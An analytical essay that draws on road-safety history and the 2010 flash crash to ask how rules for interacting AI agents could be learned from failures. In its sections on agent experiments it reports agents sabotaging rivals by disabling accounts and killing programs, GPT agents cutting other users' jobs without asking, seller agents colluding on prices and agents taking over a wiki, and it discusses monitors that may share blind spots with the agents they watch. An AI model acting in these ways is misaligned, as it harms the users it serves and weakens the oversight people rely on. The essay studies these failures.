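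The Senate passed the vehicle safety bill by 76 votes to 0 in June 1966, and the House of Representatives passed its own version by 317 to 0 in August. President Lyndon Johnson signed the vehicle safety bill on 9 September, along with the Highway Safety Act. The vehicle safety law let the federal government set safety standards for new cars, and the Highway Safety Act set up a national framework for the states' safety programmes.

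Pressure from deaths had been growing. About 36,500 people died in cars and light trucks in 1965, roughly 30 per cent more than in 1960. But people had been dying in the same way for decades, against hard dashboards and steering columns, and both Nader and the future senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had published the case for safer cars in 1959. The difference in 1966 was that Senator Ribicoff was holding hearings and a large company had embarrassed itself in front of him. When Ribicoff's staff director heard about the two men who had followed Nader, he immediately said the incident would help to strengthen the bill.

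Congress had created the new federal agency mainly to write rules, but by the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped turning crash evidence into standards and was recalling defective vehicles instead, according to Mashaw and Harfst in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. They attribute the change largely to judges, who had ruled against the agency's standards but supported its recalls.

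### What brought the death rate down

If institutions made the roads safer, their measures should account for a good part of the fall in deaths. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for the federal agency, is the most detailed attempt to test this. It covers people in cars and light trucks, whose death rate per mile fell by 81 per cent between 1960 and 2012.

Kahane began with the agency's estimates of how much each device reduces the risk of death. These came from comparing crashes of vehicles built just before and just after a model received the device. He then applied the estimates one device at a time. In his example, 1,000 drivers of cars built to the 1960 standard die in head-on crashes with other vehicles.

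| Protection added | Cut in remaining deaths | Drivers who still die |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000 |
| Steering column that absorbs the impact | 12.1% | 879 |
| Lap and shoulder belt | 42% | 510 |
| Front airbag | 25.3% | 381 |

The records contain only the 381 deaths, so Kahane worked backwards, removing the newest device first, to estimate how many people would have died without any of the devices. He estimated that vehicle technology saved 613,501 lives across all types of crash from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of the lives saved in 2012.

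He estimates that safer vehicles and greater belt use alone would have cut the death rate by 56 per cent, and that everything else alone would have cut it by 57 per cent. The reductions compound, so the first leaves 44 per cent of the original rate and the second leaves 43 per cent of that, which is 19 per cent of the original.

"Everything else" includes better roads, laws against drink-driving, faster emergency care and changes in who was driving. Kahane did not estimate how much each contributed. Most of the improvement in this category came between 1965 and 1975, when many new Interstate highways opened and the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years. The share of deaths involving drunk drivers later fell from more than 40 per cent in 1984 to 31 per cent in 2012, but an ageing population and longer suburban journeys hid the benefit in the totals.

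Seat belts provide the clearest evidence for the view that institutions made the corrections. Fewer than 15 per cent of people wore them in 1983, although carmakers had been fitting them for years and everyone must have known about crashes. The states then began to pass laws requiring people to wear them. Vehicle technology saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and about 11,300 in 1988, and the increase came mostly from people starting to use equipment they already had.

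How much credit federal standards deserve is less clear. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), a later study for the agency, estimates that safety technology saved more than 860,000 lives from 1968 to 2019. It attributes 64 per cent of these to the standards and the rest to equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily. The agency's announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* (NHTSA), however, credits the standards with all of them.

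Even the 64 per cent depends on a judgement about what carmakers would have done without a law. By 2007 they had fitted about a fifth of new cars with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The government required it in all new cars for the 2012 model year. Some of the early cars had it because customers wanted it, and others perhaps because the manufacturer expected a rule.

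FairWarning's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* reports a far higher estimate by the injury researcher Leon Robertson. He credited government policies of all kinds, including enforcement against drunk drivers, with preventing 5.8 million deaths from 1968 to 2015. His estimate is probably much too high. It implies that hundreds of thousands of people would have died each year without those policies, but people would surely have driven less on such dangerous roads or paid more for safer cars.

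Institutions can also act without passing a law. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has crash-tested new cars and published the ratings since 1995. It estimates that improvements prompted by its tests have saved nearly 50,000 lives (IIHS, 2026). The IIHS was judging its own programme, but such an effect is plausible because drivers can learn from the ratings that a car is dangerous without crashing in it themselves, and a carmaker with a poor rating can lose sales within months.

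### Peltzman's objection

Kahane's method assumes that the same dangerous crashes would have happened without the safety equipment. The economist Sam Peltzman had challenged this assumption in 1975, arguing that a driver who feels safer may drive faster and so have more crashes. His most confident finding, as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

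Engineering studies at the time implied that about 20 per cent more people would have died without the compulsory equipment. To cancel that benefit, drivers would need to have 20 per cent more crashes of the same severity. Occupants would then be no safer than before, but pedestrians would be worse off because they have no belts or padding to protect them in the extra crashes. Peltzman's figures suggested that some of the occupants' gains had come with more harm to pedestrians.

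Later researchers disagreed more about the size of this effect than about whether it exists. Crandall and Graham (1984) used national figures over time in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* and found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985) reran Peltzman's basic model with better data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no offset.

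Other studies came closer to Peltzman's result. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, estimated an offset large enough to matter, though they could not measure it precisely. Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, looked at individual drivers instead of national totals. Cautious drivers were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes, but the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker journeys. The devices may still have had a benefit too small to detect, and a finding about collisions and injuries may not hold for deaths.

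The timing of Peltzman's study may explain part of its result. Kahane later estimated that vehicle technology prevented only about 5 per cent of potential deaths among car occupants in 1972, because many older cars were still on the road and few people wore belts. An effect that small is hard to distinguish from the other things that change road deaths from year to year.

The belt laws offer a better test because states passed them at different times. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in an online record of repeated studies, reports that Anderson and colleagues found in 2023 that deaths among vehicle occupants were 5 to 9 per cent lower under "primary" laws, which let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. If such a law got another fifth of occupants to buckle up, and a belt cut their risk by the 42 per cent in Kahane's example,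 deaths would fall by about 8 per cent with no change in driving, which is within that range. It is hard to reconcile these results with the idea that riskier driving cancelled the whole benefit of belts, though it could have cancelled part of it.

Peltzman now largely accepts this. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still maintains that people respond to any safety rule in ways that undo some of its effect.

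The studies therefore support the claim that laws and standards saved many lives, but they don't show that the people who wrote them distributed the benefits fairly. Of the 613,501 lives that Kahane counted as saved by vehicle technology, only 2,935, or fewer than one in 200, belonged to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. His count leaves out lower speeds and better crossings, which also helped people on foot. Still, for most of the period federal standards dealt mainly with the safety of people who bought cars.

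### Who pays for a rule

This history suggests that accidents involving AI agents will expose problems without determining the solution, and that the people present when a rule is written may shift its burden onto others. In the case where the buyer's and seller's agents lost their connection and the goods were delivered twice, the logs are not enough to decide whether sellers should check every order for duplicates or buyers should check their accounts and return the extra goods.

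Suppose checking for duplicates costs a seller 2 cents an order, while a buyer would spend 10 cents' worth of time on it. Requiring either side to check would deal with the duplicates. A committee of sellers would be tempted to make buyers do it, although that costs five times as much overall, because the sellers wouldn't be the ones paying. People who use neither agent may have even less say. If thousands of agents repeatedly retry their orders, they could slow down a small shop's website, and its owner would be in much the same position as a pedestrian in 1920.

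This question has already come up with self-driving cars. For *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (2021), Tennant, Neels and colleagues interviewed people who work on the technology. One computer scientist at a self-driving company said its systems "educate people", and asked why the law should not change to follow the company's rules if those rules were good. Lefferts had also described his campaign as education. Tennant and colleagues want a democratic debate about new rules, because traffic rules have always favoured some ways of travelling over others. They do not deny that new rules could make roads safer.

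One objection is that some rules have no losers. Driving on the left or the right serves both drivers equally well, so a lobby would gain nothing by pushing for either. Changing an established side does cost money, as Sweden found, but choosing one at the start need not. Similarly, if two AI agents only have to agree on whether a date begins with the day or the month, it hardly matters who decides, unless either developer has already built its software around one format.

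Priority rules can also make everyone better off while favouring one side. In the crossroads game, using the earlier numbers, each party averages 1.5 without a rule. With a rule, the one who gives way gets 2 and the other gets 3. Among drivers this tends to even out, because the same person has priority at one junction and waits at the next. Someone who never drives and always has to wait for cars gets 2 every time, which is better than 1.5 but worse than the 3 he would get under the opposite rule.

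Defenders of the jaywalking laws could say that pedestrians gained from them in this sense, since the alternative was dangerous confusion. Pedestrians in 1920 would have disputed the comparison, because before cars came they could cross where they liked at little risk. Many of them thought motorists should fix the confusion.

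## The case that AI agents lack the conditions roads had

Whether crashes or campaigners did more to change the rules of the road, the change took decades, and people kept driving throughout. A pessimist can accept this history and still doubt that rules for AI agents could develop the same way.

1. Harm on the road came in small, separate events, so the country could carry on while people learned.
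2. Drivers erred largely independently. One driver's mistake did not lead thousands of others to make the same mistake that minute.
3. People adapted on the spot, by braking, waving somebody through or remembering a bad corner.
4. Drivers, cars and roads changed slowly, so a lesson from one year's crashes still applied when the law caught up.
5. AI agents may not meet any of these conditions.
6. Learning from accidents, which was tolerable on the roads, may therefore cost far more among AI agents or come too late to be useful.

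"Tolerable" can only mean here that the country survived the death toll of the 1920s and could keep trying new rules. The claim that drivers erred independently is only roughly true. The high crown of old roads drew thousands of motorists towards the middle, but they met oncoming cars at different times and places, and many were only frightened. Cars became much faster, but drivers' reactions did not, so the amber light that William Potts built in 1920 was still useful thirty years later.

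The claims about AI agents are harder to judge, because most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Two driving models and an ambulance

American drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, while Indian drivers pull over to the left. Hammond and colleagues used this difference to test what happens when drivers meet who follow different rules, each sound on its own. They had GPT-4 write examples of correct driving under each country's rule, checked the examples by hand, and gave two GPT-3.5 models extra training, called fine-tuning, on them. Another model described traffic scenes in words, and the two driving models chose what to do.

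The two fine-tuned models failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for ordinary GPT-3.5 models. The difference is far too large to be luck. Poor scene descriptions are also unlikely to explain it, since the ordinary models nearly always succeeded.

Each fine-tuned model had learned a rule that works among drivers who share it, and would probably have passed any test its own developer set. The experiment shows that such tests are not enough. It doesn't show how often agents will clash in practice, because the researchers trained the models to follow incompatible rules. A carmaker selling in both countries would give each car the local rule. The models also had no earlier encounters to learn from, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. A current model might see the other car pulling left and do the same.

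The ordinary models' success also suggests that sharing a model can help when agents only need to make the same choice, because copies of one model will often pick the same side without agreeing beforehand.

### When every agent has the same idea

Sharing a model is a handicap when agents need to do different things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents running on one model started a joint programming project at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name.

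In another of the company's tests, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They sent it up to 30 automated requests a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Human drivers also crowd onto the same road at rush hour, but they leave home at different times, and some switch to the train.

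This is correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once or in the same way because they share a model, data or software. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than its own did, because they will have different instructions and histories and will not all be copies of its Claude models, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

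Developers may be able to reduce some of this sameness with little effort. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could send their requests to option A or option B, or wait. A group completed all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. The researchers gave the agents in a group different random numbers. In one comparison, this hardly changed the number of requests sent to A, which went from 160 to 158 out of 216. But the requests were better mixed within groups, and nine of the 24 groups completed every job.

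### Agents that work for different people

Many AI agents will work for people who want different things. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios around this problem in *Worse Together*. In these scenarios, researchers shared an overnight computing budget, programmers tried to get their fixes into a release before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placed a joint order or booking. In each case there was too little of something for everyone to get what they wanted.

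The researchers compared a coordinator, one agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They used up to five recent models and normally ran each scenario 20 times. The table gives the results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The teams in the table could exchange messages.

| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
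|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

Teams failed for several reasons. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. The share that acted at all fell from 82 per cent in teams of four to 25 per cent in teams of sixteen for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, and from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5, although the larger teams also faced different scenarios. Some GPT agents instead repeatedly stopped or cut back other users' jobs without asking, which Opus 5 never did.

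In the group orders, the message with the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read it before ordering. At the clinic, often at least one Opus 5 agent had every fact that made a patient's case urgent, but nobody booked the patient in time.

A coordinator is rather like a policeman who can see every approach to a junction, and road users seldom had one. The gap between the teams and the coordinator therefore measures how much worse agents do with nobody in charge, and a team that does worse than a coordinator may still be useful. Each team also ran on a single model, so the tests did not cover agents from different developers. Because the users wanted different things, many of the failures were closer to conflict than to miscoordination in the strict sense.

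Paliskara and colleagues repaired much of the damage with simple rules. When every agent in the software scenarios had the release manager's order of priority, and a lead agent dropped the last fix in the queue, the teams reached 97 per cent and beat the coordinator. Opus 5 teams that had the order did about as well without the lead. At the clinic, three instructions raised the Opus 5 teams to 95.3 per cent and the Sonnet 5 teams to 91.8. The most important instruction was to stop sending urgent patients away with an alternative, such as a place on a waiting list.

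The researchers worked out these rules by studying records of the failures, so the feedback loop can work for AI agents. It worked here because someone had complete records of every agent, could rerun the failed cases and had the authority to give all the agents the same instruction. The patients were also imaginary, so taking time to find a remedy harmed no one.

### How far people still do the correcting

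Captain Riggs's yield sign on a Tulsa corner was an example of human-mediated correction, in which people notice the harm, judge its cause, decide what to change and adapt their own conduct. A driver who had nearly been hit at that corner did not need the sign to slow down there the next day.

AI agents can also adapt during a task, as the groups that settled on a shared name did. But the underlying model usually stays the same until its developer updates it. A new copy may start the next task with the same fault unless somebody has stored the lesson where the copy will read it.

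How well agents adapt during a task also depends on the model. Anthropic gave three copies of one model contradictory orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon treated one another as saboteurs, disabling rival accounts and killing rival programs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, agents cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in.

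The developer's staff still correct the model itself, but they are handing more of their work to AI systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports the company's estimate that in August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, collaborated on more than 90 per cent and did none of it fully autonomously.

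"Leads" means that people give broad directions and supervise while Claude does most of the work. In February, Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

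The exact figure is somewhat doubtful because a company's own model is not a neutral judge of its contribution. The figure also covers research in general and does not directly measure who corrects faults in agents that customers use. Still, a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the rating.

The figures on oversight are more relevant to correction. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. IT之家 reports that another monitor reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people.

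Software therefore detects most problems at Anthropic, while people still direct the research and examine the cases that look worst. A monitor can catch in seconds what a police department in the 1920s might have missed for years. But if the monitor and the agents run on similar models, they may have the same blind spots. A person who reads 50 transcripts a week will also struggle to spot a pattern of thousands of minor failures, and most road faults first appeared as patterns of that kind.

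Outsiders have trouble checking how far this has gone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks. It concluded that the company was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

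The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, shares some of the pessimists' concern. He argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the world must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight.

### Lessons about a model that has gone

The American yield sign got its present colours 21 years after it first appeared on a Tulsa street corner. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* dates Claude Opus 4.6 to 5 February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview to 7 April, 61 days later. It estimates from a graph that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on an index of general capability, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before.

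More capable models often, but not always, behave differently when working with others. Anthropic had groups of agents spend 12 hours building an online game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, got in one another's way and abandoned much of what they had written. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents finished more of their work, mainly by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still combined most of their work successfully.

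A manager who had watched Opus 4.6 might sensibly have barred agents from one another's files. The rule would have been pointless for Opus 4.8, and would have stopped Sonnet 5 agents from doing something they did well. Road officials seldom faced this problem, because most drivers were the same people from one year to the next.

Replacing models also removes faults. The truces reached by Mythos 5 are an example, and GPT-3.5's treatment of ambulances is no longer much of a concern. But users do not all switch models at once, so for a while agents running old and new models, which behave differently, have to interact. Sweden avoided this problem when it switched to driving on the right by stopping traffic before the change.

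Some fixes should keep working when the model changes. In the group orders, the most useful single fix was a check in the ordering system that stopped an agent from paying until it had read its messages. When the researchers reran orders that had previously failed, Opus 5 succeeded in 73.1 per cent of runs with the check and 45.5 per cent without it, while Sonnet 5 succeeded in 62.3 per cent with it and 30.3 per cent without it. The platform enforced the check, so it did not depend on how a model interpreted an instruction. Advice to the clinic agents transferred less well between models. Replacing "act on what you hear" with "look once, then act" made little difference to Opus 5 but cut Sonnet 5's success rate from 91.8 to 82.9 per cent.

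A rule built into the software through which agents interact stays in place when the models change, as a kerb or a stop sign does when the cars change. Developers who want lessons to survive the next model should put as many as they can into that software.

### Better communication

Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to reduce miscoordination. The results in *Worse Together* partly support this, but a message helps only if another agent reads it in time and acts on it. In the computing budget scenario, messages raised Opus 5 teams from 7 to 30 per cent of the best outcome. In the clinic scenario, where agents could already read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams reached 81 per cent without messages and 69.5 per cent with them.

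Training may help with that. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train agents as teams instead of relying on clever instructions. Sonnet 5's success with shared files makes the prediction more plausible. However, a developer can most easily train its agents with copies of its own models, and the hardest encounters will be with other developers' models.

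The survey's optimism also applies only to agents with nearly the same goals. It warns that greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse. When Anthropic gave competing sellers a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without the channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. This convention would have benefited the sellers at their customers' expense.

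### Mistakes that can be undone

Programmers can often undo a failure by restoring an earlier version of the code, which is not possible with a road crash. Agents also do a lot of programming. Coding made up about 44 per cent of the traffic from businesses that connect Claude to their own software, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, and Anthropic found in January 2026 that Claude's most common tasks were still mostly related to coding. Even if agents doing this work failed together, quickly and in great numbers, people could still learn from the failures without too much harm.

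This is probably the best reply to the pessimist, because it holds even if AI agents are unlike drivers. But it depends on someone noticing the mistake before its effects spread, and nearly eight in ten of the business interactions in eWeek's figures were automated.

Software work can also do harm that a backup will not repair. Restoring the code would not recover private data that agents had copied from someone else's computer. Paliskara and colleagues mention two incidents in 2026, one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one in which a group of agents took over a public wiki. They note that the agents misbehaved even though they shared the goal of solving a security task.

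Developers could have agents from different companies first work together on tasks they can retry after a failure. Agents that fail to combine two drafts of a program waste some computing time and can try again, but a patient who misses an urgent appointment may not get another in time.

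## How delay and shared failures change what can be learned from accidents

Suppose two companies' agents each get one order in 100,000 wrong, and each company takes 10 days to find and fix the fault. The harm before correction is the failure rate times the number of interactions a day times the number of days to correction. A company with 1 million interactions a day would therefore get 100 orders wrong before the fix, while one with 100 million a day would get 10,000 wrong.

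This exaggerates the harm from scale, because it holds the delay at 10 days even though evidence arrives a hundred times faster. Suppose the developers recognise the pattern after 50 failures and then need 5 days to find the cause, test a repair and release it. The busier market produces 50 failures in just over an hour.

| Interactions a day | Failures a day | Time to notice | Time to repair | Failures before the repair |
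|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 5 days | 5 days | 100 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 72 minutes | 5 days | 5,050 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 72 minutes | 72 minutes | 100 |

In symbols, the harm is *k* + *fmd*, where *k* is the number of failures it takes for somebody to notice, *f* is the failure rate, *m* is the number of interactions a day, and *d* is the part of the delay, in days, that does not shrink with scale. Only *fmd* grows with use. If developers can cut *d* as fast as *m* rises, a hundred times more use does no extra harm. If *d* comes from meetings between companies and from customers putting off updates, it probably won't shrink much.

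Scale is an advantage when a fault is rare. If one interaction in 100 million fails, 50 failures would take almost 14 years to accumulate in the smaller market and 50 days in the larger one. The larger market would have about five more failures in total, but its repair would come more than 13 years sooner.

One point in favour of learning through use is that 100 million interactions also bring a hundred times the benefit, without putting any single customer at greater risk. But in the first example, the fault is repaired after 10 million interactions in the smaller market and 505 million in the larger one. Measured by use, as when officials count road deaths per mile, learning is about fifty times slower in the larger market.

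### The flash crash of 2010

Stock exchanges have had fast automated traders for longer than almost any other institution, and their records show which parts of the delay get shorter. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell about 9 per cent and then recovered most of the loss, largely within 40 minutes.

At 2:32 that afternoon in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official finding that the company's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a program sells faster when trading volume rises, even if volume is rising because traders are alarmed.

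It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of them at first, but they and the other middlemen together never held more than 6,000. By 2:45 buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange, said the price then dropped 12.75 points, or a little over 1 per cent, in about half a second.

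Nobody could have diagnosed the problem in that time, but the exchange's software was already set up to detect such falls, and it paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The exchanges had no common pause for individual shares at the time, and those shares kept falling. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level, and these sales pushed prices down further. In 20 minutes, traders completed more than 20,000 deals at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their starting level.

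The 2010 Flash Crash is better evidence about speed than about shared software, because many programs from competing firms together produced it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern that day as on the three previous days.

The human part of the correction took far longer, according to a statement (2010) and the *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

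| Step | Time after the crash |
|---|---|
| Regulators' preliminary report | 12 days |
| Full report | Nearly 5 months |
| Exchanges file a plan for price bands | 11 months |
| SEC approves a trial of the bands | 2 years |
| Bands start operating | 2 years 11 months |
| SEC makes the bands permanent | Nearly 9 years |

The exchanges first introduced temporary trading pauses for single shares, which gave some protection during the three years before the price bands replaced them. The bands block any trade too far above or below a recent reference price, and trading pauses if the price stays at the limit. In more than nine in ten cases, a price that reaches the limit moves away within five seconds and trading does not pause.

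The bands also had faults. The exchanges sometimes calculated the reference price badly when a share opened without a trade, which caused needless pauses. On a turbulent morning in August 2015, shares reopened at poor prices and paused again. The exchanges fixed this second problem in November 2017, more than two years later.

Exchanges also had an older rule for halting the whole market, but it required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index. Even a fall that large would not have stopped trading that afternoon, because the 10 per cent trigger did not apply after 2:30. In 2012 the SEC approved a lower trigger of 7 per cent, measured on the S&P 500 and active until 3:25. The new rule first halted trading in March 2020, on four days, and these were the only cases in ten years of very fast trading. In its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022),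 the SEC concluded that the halts had worked as designed and apparently done no harm, but that the evidence that they calmed the market was not conclusive.

A halt stops all or nearly all interactions while people search for a cause, so the harm stops growing even though the search is no faster. Platforms on which AI agents trade or book appointments could also use halts, although a false alarm would stop good transactions too, and some services cannot safely stop.

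### When failures come together

So far the calculations have used average failure rates, but the average leaves out whether failures arrive singly or all at once. Let *n* be the number of agents and *p* the probability that any one of them fails on a given day. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the failures of any two agents. It is 0 if one agent's failure is no help in predicting the other's, and 1 if they always fail together. The average number of failures is *np*, and the variance, which measures how far the daily number strays from that average, is

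*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Each agent contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance in the number of daily failures, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of agents adds ρ*p*(1 − *p*). When there are many agents, there are many more pairs than agents, so even a small correlation can add more to the variance than all the individual contributions combined. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The table uses 10,000 agents and a failure probability of 0.001, which gives an average of 10 failures a day in every row.

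| ρ | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 32 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

The last column is *n* divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. When the correlation ρ is 0.1, a day's results from 10,000 agents are about as good a guide to the failure rate as results from 10 independent agents.

A correlation of about 0.1 can arise if no agents fail on 99 days in 100 and about 1,000 fail on the other day. An inspector who watched for 30 days would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If the agents failed independently at the same average rate, a day without failures would occur about once in sixty years. A month without failures is therefore much weaker evidence of safety when agents share a fault than when they fail independently.

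When failures are correlated, it is harder to learn how often they happen, but not necessarily why. A thousand simultaneous failures are hard to miss, and if they share a cause, one good log may be enough to identify it.

### Two firms and one algorithm

Farmers who plant a single crop variety can lose all of it to one disease, and computer security researchers compare machines that run the same software to such crops. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) turns the worry about shared algorithms into a mathematical argument. It also shows that a shared algorithm can do damage even without a shock like a disease.

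In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose two firms hire in turn, only one candidate is good, and separate rankings never have the same wrong person on top. Each firm's recruiters rank the good candidate first half the time, while the algorithm ranks her first 60 per cent of the time and second 12 per cent. If both firms use recruiters, one of them hires her 75 per cent of the time, because the second firm has an even chance of picking her when the first has missed her. If both use the algorithm, they share one ranking, so one of them hires her only when she is ranked first or second, which happens 72 per cent of the time.

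Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiters, though. When both use the algorithm, each gets her 36 per cent of the time. A firm that went back while the other kept the algorithm would get her only 35 per cent.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, for recruiters of any accuracy there is some better algorithm that creates this trap. The first condition is that a firm's first choice is better on average than its second, even when an independent ranking puts someone else first. The second is that a firm does better when it hires after a less accurate rival. The algorithm cannot be too much better than the recruiters, or sharing it would be best for everyone. A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), proves a limit on the total loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious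 risk there.

For AI agents, the incentive matters more than the size of the loss. A company that picks the most accurate model for itself has no reason to consider the independence that everyone loses when its competitors pick the same model.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from different companies are as different as buyers might hope. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to another 12,032. Because two good models will agree on most right answers, the researchers looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

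In the smaller group, the pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. In the larger group, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies.

Models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than chance, since people who write exam questions try to make some wrong answers tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, often because it was an attractive one. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent.

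*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for accuracy differently, by comparing how often models agree with how often they would agree by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, they score 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. The paper's full measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and takes account of how confident each model was. Among 130 models, mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. These models and Kim and colleagues' larger group came from the same public leaderboard, so the two studies are not fully independent.

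Other researchers have used the formula in the last column of the table above to calculate how many independent opinions a panel of models is equivalent to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent opinions. Adding more similar models could not raise that figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

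The human labellers were not fully independent either, but their comparable figure was 5.8 out of nine, far above the models' 2.2. Estimates for models on other tasks are similar to the models' figure here. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), 16 models that judged other models' answers were equivalent to about 4.7 independent ones, and in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were equivalent to 1.6.

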